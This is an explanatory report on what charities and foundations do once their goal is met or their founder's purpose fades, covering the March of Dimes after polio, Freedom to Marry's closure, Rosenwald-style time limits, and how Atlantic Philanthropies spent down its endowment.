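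Glasser drew up 28 criteria for the new goal. It had to be broader than polio and threaten people of every class and region, so that the foundation could go on asking everyone for small gifts. Mental health was a candidate for a while. In an oral history at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled O'Connor telling reporters in April 1955 that it was the greatest single problem facing Americans. The foundation's leaders turned it down because their virus research had little bearing on it and they couldn't think what the volunteers would do. They also rejected the problems of old age, which Glasser considered a huge public health concern, partly because O'Connor thought the chapters would find them dull.

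In July 1958 O'Connor announced a program covering polio, other viral diseases, arthritis, birth defects and disorders of the central nervous system. He had prepared an answer in case anyone asked whether the program was "a blank check to do whatever you choose". The foundation did not narrow its work to preventing birth defects until the mid-1960s, although the history published by the March of Dimes gives that as the new mission.

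The foundation's donations peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years because the public thought polio was over. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. The next year O'Connor ended the foundation's long-standing policy of paying those bills, and many volunteers left. Donations began to recover in 1965, after the foundation had settled on birth defects, but did not return to $64 million until the 1980s, when prices were roughly four times as high as in 1954. In 2008 Baghdady and Maddock reported annual revenue of $244 million, which after inflation was about half of what the public had given in 1954.

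### Freedom to Marry

Evan Wolfson, a lawyer who had written his law school thesis on same-sex marriage in 1983, launched Freedom to Marry in 2003. Its single goal was to win same-sex couples the right to marry throughout the United States. According to the history on its website, a charitable foundation seeded it with a $2.5 million challenge grant, and by 2014 it had more than 30 staff and a budget of over $13 million. The Supreme Court ruled in favor of same-sex marriage nationwide on June 26, 2015. Freedom to Marry closed eight months later, on February 29, 2016.

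Wolfson says he always meant to close the group. In *After gay marriage was legalized, the best thing happened*, written a year after the win, he calls this a promise that he and his colleagues made while they were building it. The earliest dated evidence of the plan is from 2015. In January, the month the court agreed to hear the case, he told employees they would be paid for at least three months after the decision. In March, HuffPost published an interview in which he said that if the court ruled their way, "We will close down." In an NPR report from the week of the ruling, WEAA's *After Supreme Court Decision, What's Next For Gay Rights Groups?* (2015), he describes closure as the tentative plan for months, which sounds less settled than a founding promise. He may well have made the promise in 2003, but it's only certain that donors could read about it three months before the ruling.

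The wind-down started almost at once. On July 9 more than a thousand people attended a party marking the group's "going out of business". By October it had closed its Washington office and turned off the "donate" button on its website, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015) reported. Employees could work flexible hours while they looked for jobs, and other groups were keen to hire them. Those who stayed sorted the records, which went to Yale University, and worked with the University of California at Berkeley on an oral history. Dallas Voice reported that every staff member who took part in the win also wrote about part of the campaign for a permanent website. The group had expected to close by the end of 2015, but the work took about two months longer.

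Most of the remaining money went to partner organizations. Some of it started a Freedom to Marry Global Fund, which promotes same-sex marriage in other countries, so even this closure involved a little goal succession. Several employees moved to a new group, Freedom for All Americans, which campaigned for laws against discrimination and at first worked out of Freedom to Marry's New York office. NPR described it as "a kind of a reincarnation", with the same strategy and many of the same people.

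### What other campaigns did

Most of the other groups that had worked on marriage carried on. The Human Rights Campaign, the largest of them, said it would not shrink, and turned to discrimination law and elections. GLAD, the Massachusetts legal group that had argued the case, wanted schools to teach gay history. These groups had never worked only on marriage, so they still had unmet goals. Mara Keisling, who ran the National Center for Transgender Equality, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that nobody who was paying attention thought marriage was even the movement's primary purpose.

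Marc Solomon, Freedom to Marry's campaign director, told NPR that donations to the movement might decline "if we're not creative", and that advocates would have to create "a real demand" for their work. The polio foundation had the same worry about donations in 1954, when Glasser told O'Connor that donors gave out of "fantasy hope". He wrote that any new program had to promise that research might someday solve the problem, even if that day was far off.

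One other marriage group, the American Foundation for Equal Rights, did close. It had paid for a lawsuit against California's ban on same-sex marriage, and in August 2015 it announced that it would go out of business. The Advocate (2015) called the news unexpected.

Smaller campaigns have ended in various ways:

- **Pay toilets.** In 1970 a nineteen-year-old, Ira Gessel, founded the Committee to End Pay Toilets in America in Dayton, Ohio. At the time it was common for public toilet stalls to have locks that opened for a dime. The committee helped to get rid of them in many cities and states, and it dissolved in 1976.
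- **Marriage in one state.** Love Makes a Family, a Connecticut group, disbanded in 2009, the year after same-sex couples won the right to marry there. Most other states still didn't allow it.
- **Marriage in Canada.** Canadians for Equal Marriage was a coalition that included labor and student federations. It has done little since Parliament passed the Civil Marriage Act in 2005. Its members had their own work to go back to, so the coalition could simply go quiet.
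- **War in Central America.** American churches and policy groups formed the Central America Working Group in 1983 to oppose US support for armies that were killing civilians. When the wars ended, it pressed for governments to carry out the peace agreements. Its members then decided not to disband, and it is now the Latin America Working Group.

The Central America group started with one or two paid staff in borrowed rooms and still found a reason to continue. Its case counts against the idea that organizations survive mainly to protect salaries and offices.

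### Is a precise goal enough?

An organization with a precise goal may not close after reaching it, even though people can tell that it has finished. The polio foundation, for example, stayed open.

| | Polio foundation | Freedom to Marry |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of success | Announcement that the vaccine worked, April 12, 1955 | Supreme Court ruling, June 26, 2015 |
| Work left over | Vaccinating the public and caring for patients | Enforcing the ruling |
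| Support | Small yearly gifts and 3,100 chapters | Grants, donations and about 30 staff |
| Could staff go elsewhere? | Probably, since other health agencies had asked the foundation to run them | Yes, other groups hired them |
| Did it announce beforehand that it would close? | No | Yes, at least three months before |
| Outcome | New goals in 1958 | Closed in 2016 |

O'Connor understood in 1951 that a vaccine would make the foundation obsolete, and he used the warning to prepare a new program. The vagueness of the foundation's mission can't explain why it continued. Roosevelt had given it the mission "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, which describes an activity and not a result.

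In 2003 the March of Dimes set out to cut the rate of premature births by at least 15 percent by 2010. The rate rose instead, and in 2008 the organization extended the campaign to 2020. The goal was precise enough for anyone to see that the campaign had failed, but nobody had said that it would end if it fell short.

A precise goal isn't necessary either. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* describes Full Frame, which closed while its founder still talked about its work partly in the present tense. Full Frame paid 19 longtime collaborators to keep promoting its approach for at least 18 months.

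The unfinished work probably mattered more. In 1955 the polio foundation had a vaccine, but most of the country had yet to receive it, and thousands of patients depended on the chapters to pay their hospital bills. If the foundation had closed that summer, somebody else would have had to take on both jobs. Freedom to Marry also left work unfinished. Some Texas clerks refused to issue marriage licenses in the week of the ruling, and Reason reported that a sociologist worried the group was quitting too soon, since some Southern states took years to desegregate their schools after the Supreme Court told them to. But other groups were ready to do this work. Within days, Lambda Legal, which brings gay rights lawsuits, put up a website to track trouble spots.

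The objection to closing was reasonable, because a court can reverse itself and a legal right may still need defending after it is won. Freedom to Marry had helped draft the Respect for Marriage Act, and Congress passed a version of it in 2022, when people feared that the Supreme Court might reconsider same-sex marriage. Freedom to Marry had closed six years earlier, so others did the lobbying.

Announcing the closure may also have helped, because Wolfson would have had to publicly break his word to reporters, donors and his own staff to keep the group open. He thought the plan was one reason the campaign succeeded, because nobody was going to "flail around trying to keep ourselves in business". An announcement isn't essential, though, since the American Foundation for Equal Rights closed without much warning.

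It's hard to conclude more from so few cases, and the two leaders' personalities might explain the whole difference. O'Connor ran the polio foundation for more than thirty years and said he had started to enjoy it. Wolfson had spent 32 years on a single cause and was looking forward to doing something else.

### The case for finding a new goal

The March of Dimes did a lot of good after polio, which supports O'Connor's argument for continuing. It helped build the Salk Institute, a major center for biological research. It called for a regional network of intensive care units for newborns, and major hospitals set up these units. Its campaign to get women to take folic acid, along with a federal requirement to add the vitamin to grain, reduced a group of serious birth defects. If the board had closed the foundation in 1955 on principle, it would have given up the chance to do any of this.

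However, an organization's people, money and knowledge can still be used after it closes. Freedom to Marry's staff took what they had learned to other campaigns. Defending goal succession requires showing that the organization did more good with its new goal than the same people and donors would have done elsewhere. Nobody can measure that for the March of Dimes, but the way its leaders chose the goal is a reason for some doubt. They looked for a problem to suit the existing organization, and so passed over mental illness and old age. Dron found that staff also objected strongly to choosing birth defects, because for years they would have to refuse care to the largest group of affected children, those with mental disabilities or several malformations that medicine couldn't yet treat.

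Dron observes that birth defects proved even harder to eliminate than germs, "which ensured long-term program viability". Baghdady and Maddock report that the leaders preferred problems with solutions, so it would be unfair to infer that O'Connor wanted one he could never solve. But the leaders had no plan to close the organization if they solved the problem of birth defects, either.

An organization that adopts a new goal can also get in the way of others already pursuing it. The Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation's national officers agreed to a merger, but its chapters refused, and the foundation asked O'Connor to stay out of arthritis for a year during talks. He replied that diseases "are not the personal property of individual organizations" and went ahead. By 1963 the doctors' association behind the foundation was worried about confused donors and duplicated work. The next year O'Connor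 gave up his arthritis program to a strengthened Arthritis Foundation, and his own director of medical care became its president. O'Connor was therefore capable of ending a program if another organization could do the work.

His argument is strongest when the organization itself is what's valuable and can't easily be handed to anyone else. Thirty campaigners can find new jobs, but a network of 3,100 chapters used to working together would be very hard to rebuild. That was a good reason to keep the polio foundation going in 1958, but it became weaker as headquarters merged chapters to save money, leaving 52 by 2008.

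## Time limits as a defense against mission drift

Basil O'Connor could give the polio foundation a new goal because nobody had set a date for it to close. Some donors set a closing date to prevent later trustees from changing how their money is used in this way. They fear mission drift, an organization's gradual movement away from its founders' purpose. Other donors set a closing date for nearly the opposite reason, because trustees may keep following the founder's instructions long after they have stopped making sense.

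### Turgot's leper hospitals

The French economist Anne Robert Jacques Turgot made both complaints in *Fondation* (1757), an article for the *Encyclopédie*. A foundation in his day was a sum of money set aside forever for a purpose such as a hospital or the saying of masses. Turgot doubted that founders could pass on their zeal to the people they paid to carry out their wishes. Someone who enters a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, he wrote, while the staff hand out food and medicine without interest. The staff also have a guaranteed income, so they don't have to earn it. Appointing inspectors doesn't help, because inspectors can be just as lazy or corrupt and would need inspecting too.

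A foundation could even keep its staff after losing its purpose. When inflation eroded a hospital's fixed income, the managers cut beds but kept paying the chaplains.

Even if the staff stayed faithful, the need might disappear. Turgot observed that leper hospitals still covered Europe although leprosy had almost vanished. They survived because some people profited from them, and because abolishing an old institution took a long time even after everyone agreed it was useless.

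He wanted people to meet temporary needs through voluntary subscriptions, which would stop when the need did, and he proposed no closing dates. He also thought the government had every right to suppress old foundations, since private bodies "ought not to exist a moment after they have ceased to be useful." Within about forty years much of this suppression had happened, rather violently. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) describes the loss of school endowments that founders had generally meant to last forever.

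### Mill's fifty or a hundred years

By 1869 few people in Britain still denied that the state could change the purpose of an old endowment. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had supported this shift in opinion, but in "Endowments", an essay in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, he complained that reformers were now going too far. One of them wanted to ban all gifts to public causes except those made through a publicly controlled body. Mill thought this would leave unpopular ideas at the mercy of the majority. His example was a bequest for an animal hospital, which he thought sensible even though the newspapers had laughed at it.

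Mill's compromise was to protect the founder's purpose for a fixed term of fifty to a hundred years, after which the state could alter or replace it. Any new purpose had to be permanent, so that a government short of cash wouldn't spend the money on its running costs. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* (1869) agreed with the principle but argued that thirty to forty years was enough, since many of the protected schemes would be silly.

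Mill's time limit applies to the founder's authority and not to the institution, which might never close. This solves the problem of the leper hospitals while keeping the endowment. It would not reassure a founder who fears that strangers will one day use the money against his beliefs, because Mill's plan allows this.

### Rosenwald's argument, step by step

Julius Rosenwald made his fortune at Sears, Roebuck, and his foundation, the Rosenwald Fund, helped build schools for Black children in the American South. In April 1928 he wrote to its trustees, telling them to spend all its money, including its capital, within 25 years of his death. His grandson Peter Ascoli quotes the letter in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*. Rosenwald wrote that trustees of large funds tend to hoard capital, that old organizations almost always become bureaucratic, and that "coming generations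 can be relied upon to provide for their own needs."

He made the case publicly the next year in two magazine articles, the more scholarly of which was "The Principles of Public Giving" in the *Atlantic Monthly*. One of his examples was the Mullanphy fund in St. Louis, which existed to help travelers stranded on their way west by covered wagon. The railroad had made the fund pointless, but its terms kept the money in a vault. The news agency JTA reported that he compared philanthropic money to biblical manna, which melted at the end of each day.

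The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The problem that a foundation was set up to solve will change or disappear.
2. New trustees who never knew the founder will replace the ones who did.
3. Trustees and staff will become cautious, and routine will take over.
4. Later generations will have rich donors of their own, so they will lose little if today's money runs out.
5. A foundation should therefore spend its capital within about a generation.

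An end date limits how long the first three problems can last, but it doesn't prevent any of them. If the polio foundation had been set to close 25 years after Roosevelt created it, it would still have had eight years left when the vaccine arrived.

Trustees can also turn over many times in 25 years. As a precaution against bureaucracy, Rosenwald and his director, Edwin Embree, limited every trustee except themselves to six consecutive years. Rosenwald died in 1932, so everyone who had served with him except Embree would have had to step down by 1938, 19 years before the deadline. The term limit was meant to prevent the third problem, but it made the second worse. This may not have bothered Rosenwald much, since he thought donors who restricted their trustees' choices were insulting them.

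An end date does more to counter caution, at least by forcing trustees to spend. Irene Diamond set up the Aaron Diamond Foundation in the 1980s and gave it ten years to spend its money, mostly on AIDS research. It paid out $20 million to $25 million a year. Mossu and Grant-Poitras (2025), in *Limited-life foundations*, report that it would have spent only about $6 million a year at the legal minimum. But spending quickly doesn't ensure spending well. Until the money runs out, the staff of a limited-life foundation have the same guaranteed income that Turgot blamed for idleness.

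The fourth step is a prediction about how generous other people will be, and an end date makes it matter more. Harvard's president, A. Lawrence Lowell, told Rosenwald he was less sure future generations would be as generous. If Lowell was right, the donors who spent everything made the shortage of charitable money worse.

An end date also doesn't fix a founder's plan that was bad from the start. Turgot's example was the asylums for repentant women, which required applicants to prove they had led a debauched life. A deadline ends a bad plan sooner, but trustees may also carry it out faster.

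The *Atlantic* essay proposed a less strict rule than the one Rosenwald set for his own fund. Donors would allow trustees to spend up to 5 or 10 percent of the capital each year on top of the income. A foundation that spent 10 percent of its remaining capital each year would have about 7 percent of the original amount left after 25 years, and it would never have to close.

### Rosenwald, Olin and Ford

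The Rosenwald Fund closed in 1948, sixteen years after its founder's death and nine years before its deadline. Its trustees evidently treated that date as a maximum, which is some evidence that they were not trying to keep the fund alive, but they may also have had little left to spend. Rosenwald had given the fund Sears shares. It had been worth $40 million just before the 1929 stock market crash, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund a Precursor of the Gates Foundation*.

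Mossu and Grant-Poitras call it the first limited-life foundation in the United States, but Wooster (1998) notes in *Should Foundations Live Forever?* that George Peabody put a fifty-year limit on his foundation in 1867.

The industrialist John M. Olin copied Rosenwald's 25-year rule because he wanted people who shared his belief in free enterprise to spend his money while such people could still be found. Rosenwald, by contrast, trusted future trustees and did not want a dead donor's wishes to bind them. Olin's foundation closed in 2005. James Piereson, who ran it until the end, thought the limit had increased its influence on American politics because it could spend its capital more aggressively. Piereson is not a neutral judge, but the foundation did close on time, without coming under the control of people Olin would have disliked.

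Olin's trustees wanted to avoid the Ford Foundation's example. Henry Ford II, the carmaker's grandson, resigned from its board in the 1970s. The Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* reports that he cited the foundation's anti-capitalist undertones, and argues that it now often promotes ideas at odds with the capitalism that paid for it.

Ford's defenders have a good reply. The foundation's 1936 charter dedicated the money to scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare, and did not require the foundation to defend capitalism. Henry Ford II himself commissioned the late-1940s study that became the basis for its postwar work on peace, democracy and education. He later called philanthropy a "creature of capitalism", as quoted in The Atlantic, but the phrase describes where the money came from, not what the founders said to do with it. A foundation would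 find it hard to drift from a purpose as broad as the public welfare. The quarrel was over what the Fords would have wanted, and they had left very little guidance.

### Changing the purpose without closing

Courts can revise a charitable trust whose original purpose has become impossible, under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". One example is the Massachusetts case *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867). Francis Jackson of Boston died in 1861 and left trustees $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery through books, newspapers and lectures, and another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. While the judges were considering his will, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

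Lawyers for some of Jackson's heirs argued that his purpose was complete and the trust had nothing left to do. The court disagreed and, in effect, carried out a goal succession on his behalf. It directed the larger sum to an association that educated and supported freed people in the South, and the smaller one to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

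Jackson had also left $5,000 to campaign for women's rights, through a board that was to last until women had the same rights as men. The court struck down that bequest because changing the law didn't count as charity.

Cy-près keeps the money in use for a purpose close to the founder's, which an end date can't do. But it applies only if someone goes to court and the original purpose has failed. That makes it little use against gradual drift, where the trustees can always say they are still pursuing the purpose in a modern way.

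Many boards can depart from a founder's intentions without going to court. *Perpetuity or Bust* (2025), a guide by Mintz and Hagle, two lawyers at the MacArthur Foundation, cites a study of the governing documents of the fifty largest American foundations. The study found that boards had more freedom than they might realize, and that many had amended the founder's intentions when they thought it necessary. Rosenwald would have welcomed this freedom, while Olin would have strongly objected to it. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, Heather Higgins concludes that most legal devices for enforcing a donor's wishes don't work and that only a time limit does.

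Donors can also let trustees decide whether to close. Simon Guggenheim, whose foundation was created in 1925 and is still open a century later, allowed his trustees to spend its capital but told them he hoped they would do so only in an emergency.

### Limits imposed by law

Before the First World War, John D. Rockefeller's staff asked Congress for a federal charter for the Rockefeller Foundation and offered to close the foundation after 100 years. Wooster recounts that Congress still refused, and in 1913 they got a charter from New York with no time limit.

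In 1969 Senator Albert Gore Sr. proposed limiting the life of foundations, an idea he took from Representative Wright Patman, one of their fiercest critics. Ascoli, like Mintz and Hagle, gives the limit as 25 years, while Mossu and Grant-Poitras give it as 40, perhaps because the proposal changed. The Senate rejected the limit. Congress instead required foundations to pay out at least 6 percent of their assets a year, and cut the minimum to 5 percent in 1976. It chose a rate that would let a foundation with ordinary investment returns operate indefinitely.

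Wooster thinks foundations should close within 25 years of the donor's death, but he opposes any law requiring them to. A compulsory limit would also have made a closing date much weaker evidence of a foundation's motives, since every foundation would have had one.

### The case for lasting forever

Supporters of perpetual foundations point out that some problems take several lifetimes to solve, and that nobody can know which new ones will arise. A permanent foundation can support an unfashionable field of research for decades, and its staff can learn from their mistakes. Mill made a similar argument for endowed schools, which could wait many years for the results of good teaching, while schools run for profit had to please parents immediately. If every large foundation spent down at once, there might also be too few competent organizations to absorb the money.

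Investment growth is the other main argument. Suppose two foundations start with equal endowments and earn the same returns, but the first spends 5 percent of its assets each year and the second spends 6 percent. The first gives less initially, but its annual giving overtakes the second's once 0.05 × 0.95<sup>*t*</sup> is greater than 0.06 × 0.94<sup>*t*</sup>, where *t* is the number of years. That takes about 17 years whatever the return. Mintz and Hagle cite a simulation based on 1950 to 1998 in which it took 19. Total giving takes longer to catch up, a little over 30 years if the return is 8 percent.

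The calculation values a grant in 1968 the same as one in 1950. That may be reasonable for a scholarship fund, but Irene Diamond had a strong reason to give sooner, because people were dying of AIDS and research was short of money.

### How different limited-life foundations are

Ostrower (2009), in *Limited Life Foundations*, compared the two kinds using a 2003 survey of 850 American foundations with paid staff. Seventy planned to close and 650 planned to last forever. She also interviewed leaders of 29 foundations that had planned to close or been undecided. (Atlantic Philanthropies, which was itself closing, paid for the research.)

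On most questions the two groups gave similar answers. They had similar goals for their grants and were equally likely to make long-term ones. They also had about the same number of staff, which doesn't suggest that an end date prevents bureaucracy. One interviewee who had worked with two closing foundations said you couldn't identify them by their grantmaking.

| Ostrower's survey | Limited-life | Perpetual |
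|---|---|---|
| Consider the founder's wishes very important (founder dead) | 91% | 65% |
| Founder's interests were very important in recent grants (founder dead) | 58% | 37% |
| Often give grants for general running costs | 46% | 36% |
| Seriously consider unsolicited applications | 42% | 59% |
| Rate their own asset management as excellent | 24% | 37% |

The first row is the best evidence that time limits protect the founder's purpose, especially because Ostrower found no significant difference where the founder was still alive. But half of the 70 limited-life foundations had a living donor, so the 91 percent comes from only about 35 foundations. That figure also measures what the foundations said they valued, not whether they did what the founder wanted. And founders who care a lot about having their wishes followed may be more likely both to set an end date and to pick loyal trustees,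 in which case the choice of trustees could explain most of the difference.

Marks for asset management are lower because a foundation nearing its end has to move its money into safer investments that earn less.

Ostrower was struck by how seldom the limited-life foundations connected their closing date with their goals. Some donors chose to set a closing date because they had no children to take over, and others because they disliked the idea of a permanent institution. A few later came to think that the deadline had improved their giving, though they had chosen it for other reasons.

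## Running the last years of a spend-down foundation

Once trustees have set a closing date, they have to decide how much to spend each year. Suppose they want to spend the same amount every year and have nothing left at the end. The amount then depends on the endowment *E*, the yearly return after inflation *r*, and the number of years left *n*:

annual spending = *E* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

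The formula converts each future payment into the amount needed today to fund it. A payment of $1.05 million due in a year requires $1 million now if the money earns 5 percent a year. The amounts for all *n* payments must add up to the endowment.

A foundation with $1 billion earning 5 percent a year can spend $50 million a year if it never closes. It can spend $58.3 million a year, or 17 percent more, if it closes in 40 years, and $80.2 million, or 60 percent more, if it closes in 20. A donor who wants to close a foundation so that it can make bigger grants therefore has to close it fairly soon.

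### Why losses matter more near the end

With three payments left, the 20-year foundation should have $218.5 million. If it then lost 20 percent in a market crash, it would have $174.8 million. It could make the next two payments in full, but it would have less than $30 million for the last one.

To make all three payments, the foundation would have to earn 17.9 percent a year instead of 5. The same loss at the start of its life would have been much easier to make up.

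| Payments left when the 20 percent loss happens | Yearly return needed to make them all in full |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 17.9% |
| 1 | 31.3% |

After a 20 percent investment loss, the trustees could cut every remaining payment by a fifth, unless they have already promised the money. Late in a foundation's life, they have usually promised much of it. In July 2012 Atlantic Philanthropies had $2.2 billion and had yet to grant $1.3 billion of it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Atlantic Philanthropies Lays Out Strategy for 2016 Wind Down* (2012). A 20 percent loss would have cost it $440 million. If the other $900 million was for existing promises and running costs, the loss would have removed about a third of the money for new grants.

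A perpetual foundation can wait for markets to recover, so it often keeps 60 percent or more of its money in riskier long-term investments. Proscio (2010), in *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies*, explains that the safest choice for Atlantic would have been bonds that keep pace with inflation and mature when each year's grants fall due. But these earned only about 2 percent after inflation, while Atlantic expected close to 6 percent from its portfolio. Over 15 years, $1 billion supports $103 million a year in spending at 6 percent and $78 million at 2 percent, so complete safety would have reduced the grants by about a quarter.

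Atlantic's board chose a compromise in 2003, moving much of the money into hedge funds that aimed for steady returns and keeping its private equity (stakes in companies that don't trade on a stock exchange). After deciding to do so in late 2006, it also sold its remaining shares, bonds and commodities, worth close to $750 million, although some observers thought this was too early. In the financial crisis that followed, its endowment fell 16 percent from peak to trough, while many similar institutions lost twice as much.

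This is some evidence for the strategy, though Atlantic was also lucky in its timing. Philip Coates, its chief investment officer, said in Philanthropy Management's *Achieving closure* (2012) that strong returns before the crisis had put the endowment well above its planned path, and the crisis only brought it back. He thought such investments probably suited only larger funds, which have the staff to check them properly.

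### Atlantic's first ten years with a closing date

In October 1999, Feeney formally told the board for the first time, in a 200-word memo, that he wanted to spend everything. He proposed giving $450 million a year and closing in 20 to 30 years. But at that rate, even $4 billion earning 5.6 percent (roughly the figures the trustees worked with a few years later) would have run out in under 13 years.

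The trustees liked the idea but took no formal decision. One of them told Proscio that a resolution was almost unnecessary, because at the current rate of grantmaking the foundation would run out of money anyway. John Healy, who became chief executive in 2001, thought the silence would cause trouble, since the staff could also work out that their jobs would end. He asked the board whether they were "here for the long term".

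At a workshop in January 2002, the trustees settled on spending about $400 million a year, with 2016 as the earliest end date. A foundation with $4 billion earning 5.6 percent a year could spend almost exactly that much annually for 15 years before running out. Healy noted that even then the trustees passed no formal resolution.

The plan ran into trouble within months. Markets were falling, and by June the investment office was warning that the endowment was shrinking rapidly. The trustees cut the budgets for the next few years to between $200 million and $350 million. Then markets recovered and the foundation began to overspend. In September 2005 Healy and Coates showed the trustees what could happen by 2016:

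- With normal returns, the plan would last until the end of 2016 even if the foundation overspent by $20 million a year for four years.
- With no return for over a year, the plan would still last if the foundation kept to its budget, but overspending would shorten it by a year.
- With no return in the first year and a 10 percent loss in the next, the plan would be a year shorter, or two years shorter with the overspending.

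They also asked how much room there was for more unbudgeted grants, and answered "NOT MUCH" on a slide. Some trustees worried instead that giving too little would keep the foundation open past its closing date. The board decided that overspending was the greater risk.

Planning for the closure itself went more slowly. A staff team started work on it in 2005, but Healy announced his retirement the next year, and some trustees wanted to slow down until his successor arrived. His successor, Gara LaMarche, wrote a paper in 2008 in which he tried to imagine Atlantic's end and work backward from it. The board heard about a new planning process in 2009.

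In The Atlantic Philanthropies' *2020 Hindsights* (2018), a list of lessons, the foundation's former and current staff and board admitted that it went on making grants into 2011 much as before, sometimes as if it were perpetual. The foundation had hired too many people between 2004 and 2010, some for nonessential jobs, and later cut staff so fast that some tasks had nobody to do them. It had also started projects that needed more time than it had left, including an ambitious attempt to reform American schools.

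The board and its founder disagreed about how to work, too. Feeney liked to visit places, spot an opportunity and commit money, sometimes before the board had finished discussing it. The directors wanted more planning. The conflict ended in 2011, when LaMarche and some board members left and Christopher Oechsli took over. Atlantic had a final grantmaking plan in 2012, ten years after deciding to close and four years before its last grants.

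Proscio's account of the early years is more favorable. He found it striking how long Atlantic had run good programs without thinking much about its end, and quoted a senior employee who suspected that the daily work of a closing foundation might not differ much from any other's. That view seems reasonable for 2004 but not for 2011. Atlantic's slow start also didn't stop it from closing, because its large grants were using up its money whether or not anyone had planned the last few years.

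### Larger grants at the end

Atlantic had planned to build up its grants over two or three years, keep them level for ten, and then taper them so that grantees could get used to having less. *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2014) describes how the board changed this plan, keeping the closing date but adding a last round of large grants, called Global Opportunity and Leverage, to make the most of what the foundation had already done. Some of the money went to organizations that Atlantic had never supported.

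To make room, the foundation ended its older programs sooner than planned. The offices in South Africa and Viet Nam closed at the end of 2013. That year the staff had to handle grants they had postponed while planning, grants already due, and final grants they had brought forward. They no longer had a fixed budget to use up, so they had to justify each grant separately.

Two of Atlantic Philanthropies' late projects turned out very differently. One was supposed to prepare public school students in Northern California for jobs in health care. It depended on several organizations that had never worked together, and its program officer was due to leave within months. Atlantic also paid out most of the five-year grants in the first 18 months because it was running out of time. The project had difficulties from the start, and two of the organizations changed leaders. The other project raised capital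 for health care in poor communities. Its program officer was also leaving, but she arranged for a consulting firm that knew the project to work with the grantee. The project met all its targets, and other investors eventually put in three times as much as Atlantic. According to Atlantic, many of its leaders came to think they should have started planning this last phase several years earlier.

The foundation began converting its investments to cash in 2015 and finished by the end of 2016. Its leaders knew they might give up tens of millions of dollars in earnings, but a loss could have left them unable to pay grants they had already promised. Until the conversion was finished, they calculated how much they could still give by counting investments at 5 to 25 percent below their value and holding back a reserve for lawsuits and other surprises.

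Atlantic still owed Cornell University $120 million of a $350 million grant for a new campus in New York. It paid by handing over its remaining private equity, worth almost $160 million, and Cornell paid back the difference as the investments produced cash. A trustee, Harvey Dale, had proposed something similar in 2007. He argued that Atlantic could earn more by keeping some long-term investments and passing them on at the end to institutions that could wait for the cash. Other trustees were uneasy, and one called the idea "shadow perpetuity." The Cornell transfer, though, paid off a grant Atlantic had already promised.

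After 2016, Atlantic only paid out grants it had already awarded. *Limited Life, Unlimited Impact* (Oechsli, 2021) dates the last payments and the foundation's closure to December 2020, three months after Feeney signed the dissolution papers.

The foundation also had to decide what to do with its records. It had about 600 evaluations and analytic papers, many of them long and technical, and individual employees kept much other information in their filing cabinets and computers. By September 2021 Cornell had catalogued the whole archive and opened most of it to the public. Oechsli writes that the archive has filters for sensitive and personal information but that nobody has tried to edit out the foundation's mistakes. Outsiders should eventually find it easier to check Atlantic's own version of events.

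### What the grantees lost

*2020 Hindsights* draws on no interviews with grantees, which is a large gap. Its contributors accepted that some grantees were left scrambling for money after relying on Atlantic as their only or main funder, though they thought some of these hadn't taken full responsibility for finding other sources. Proscio, who interviewed grantees for his series, reports in *A Foundation Confronts Its Final Priorities* that in 2014 many found other donors or shrank to fit a smaller budget, but others were struggling to do either.

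Atlantic announced its closure more than a decade ahead, but it still surprised people. The head of one major grantee told Proscio, around 2010, that most nonprofits plan two or three years ahead and that nobody at the organization could spend all their time thinking about 2020. The last round of large grants made the closure harder to believe. Some organizations whose funding had ended saw Atlantic giving away a lot of money in 2014 and assumed they could apply.

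The simplest way to protect a grantee would be to give it an endowment, but this is expensive. At a 5 percent return, it takes about $20 million to provide $1 million a year forever, but only about $4.3 million to provide it for five years. Atlantic decided against endowments and tried cheaper methods.

| What Atlantic tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Making grantees raise matching money | Strong fundraisers managed it. Smaller groups struggled, and often got only one-time gifts |
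| Encouraging small groups to merge, especially in Ireland | Few would go further than working together |
| Bringing in other foundations early | Funders of school discipline reform continued. A group of funders opposing the death penalty stayed together, but its work faced an uncertain future |
| Working with governments | Ireland and Northern Ireland took up the children's services that had tested well. Viet Nam adopted a training model for local doctors nationwide |
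| Paying for buildings | Several activist groups near Cape Town got a shared home |
| Setting up new organizations under former staff | Two of them attracted other funders |

The matching requirement could even harm grantees. Many foundations support an organization for only a few years, so a grantee that turned to a new donor to match Atlantic's last grant might not get another grant from that donor later. Working with governments had the best results, partly because a government can keep paying after a foundation closes. However, Atlantic reported these results itself, within a few years of the final grants, so they don't show how many grantees lasted.

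The MAVA Foundation, a Swiss family foundation, gave about $80 million a year to nature conservation and planned to close in 2022. Its director, Mansson (2020), described its work in *The Experiences of a Foundation With a Limited Life*. The founder, Luc Hoffmann, had intended the closing date from the start and told her about it when he offered her the job in 2010. She thought it seemed "ridiculously far away."

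In 2015, MAVA started telling its grantees that it wasn't sure what would happen in 2022 but was planning as if it would close. The grantees didn't take this seriously. MAVA then told them plainly that it would close and all funding would end. Even so, one person asked Mansson how they could get at the Hoffmann family's money afterwards.

Hoffmann had believed in paying for important work whether or not anyone else would, so MAVA sometimes covered the whole cost of a project. At the end of 2018, 47 percent of its direct grantees relied on it for at least 30 percent of their money. In a survey that year, 85 percent of current grantees were confident or very confident that they could replace MAVA's funding. But 75 percent of former grantees said their work had shrunk or, in rare cases, stopped when the funding ended.

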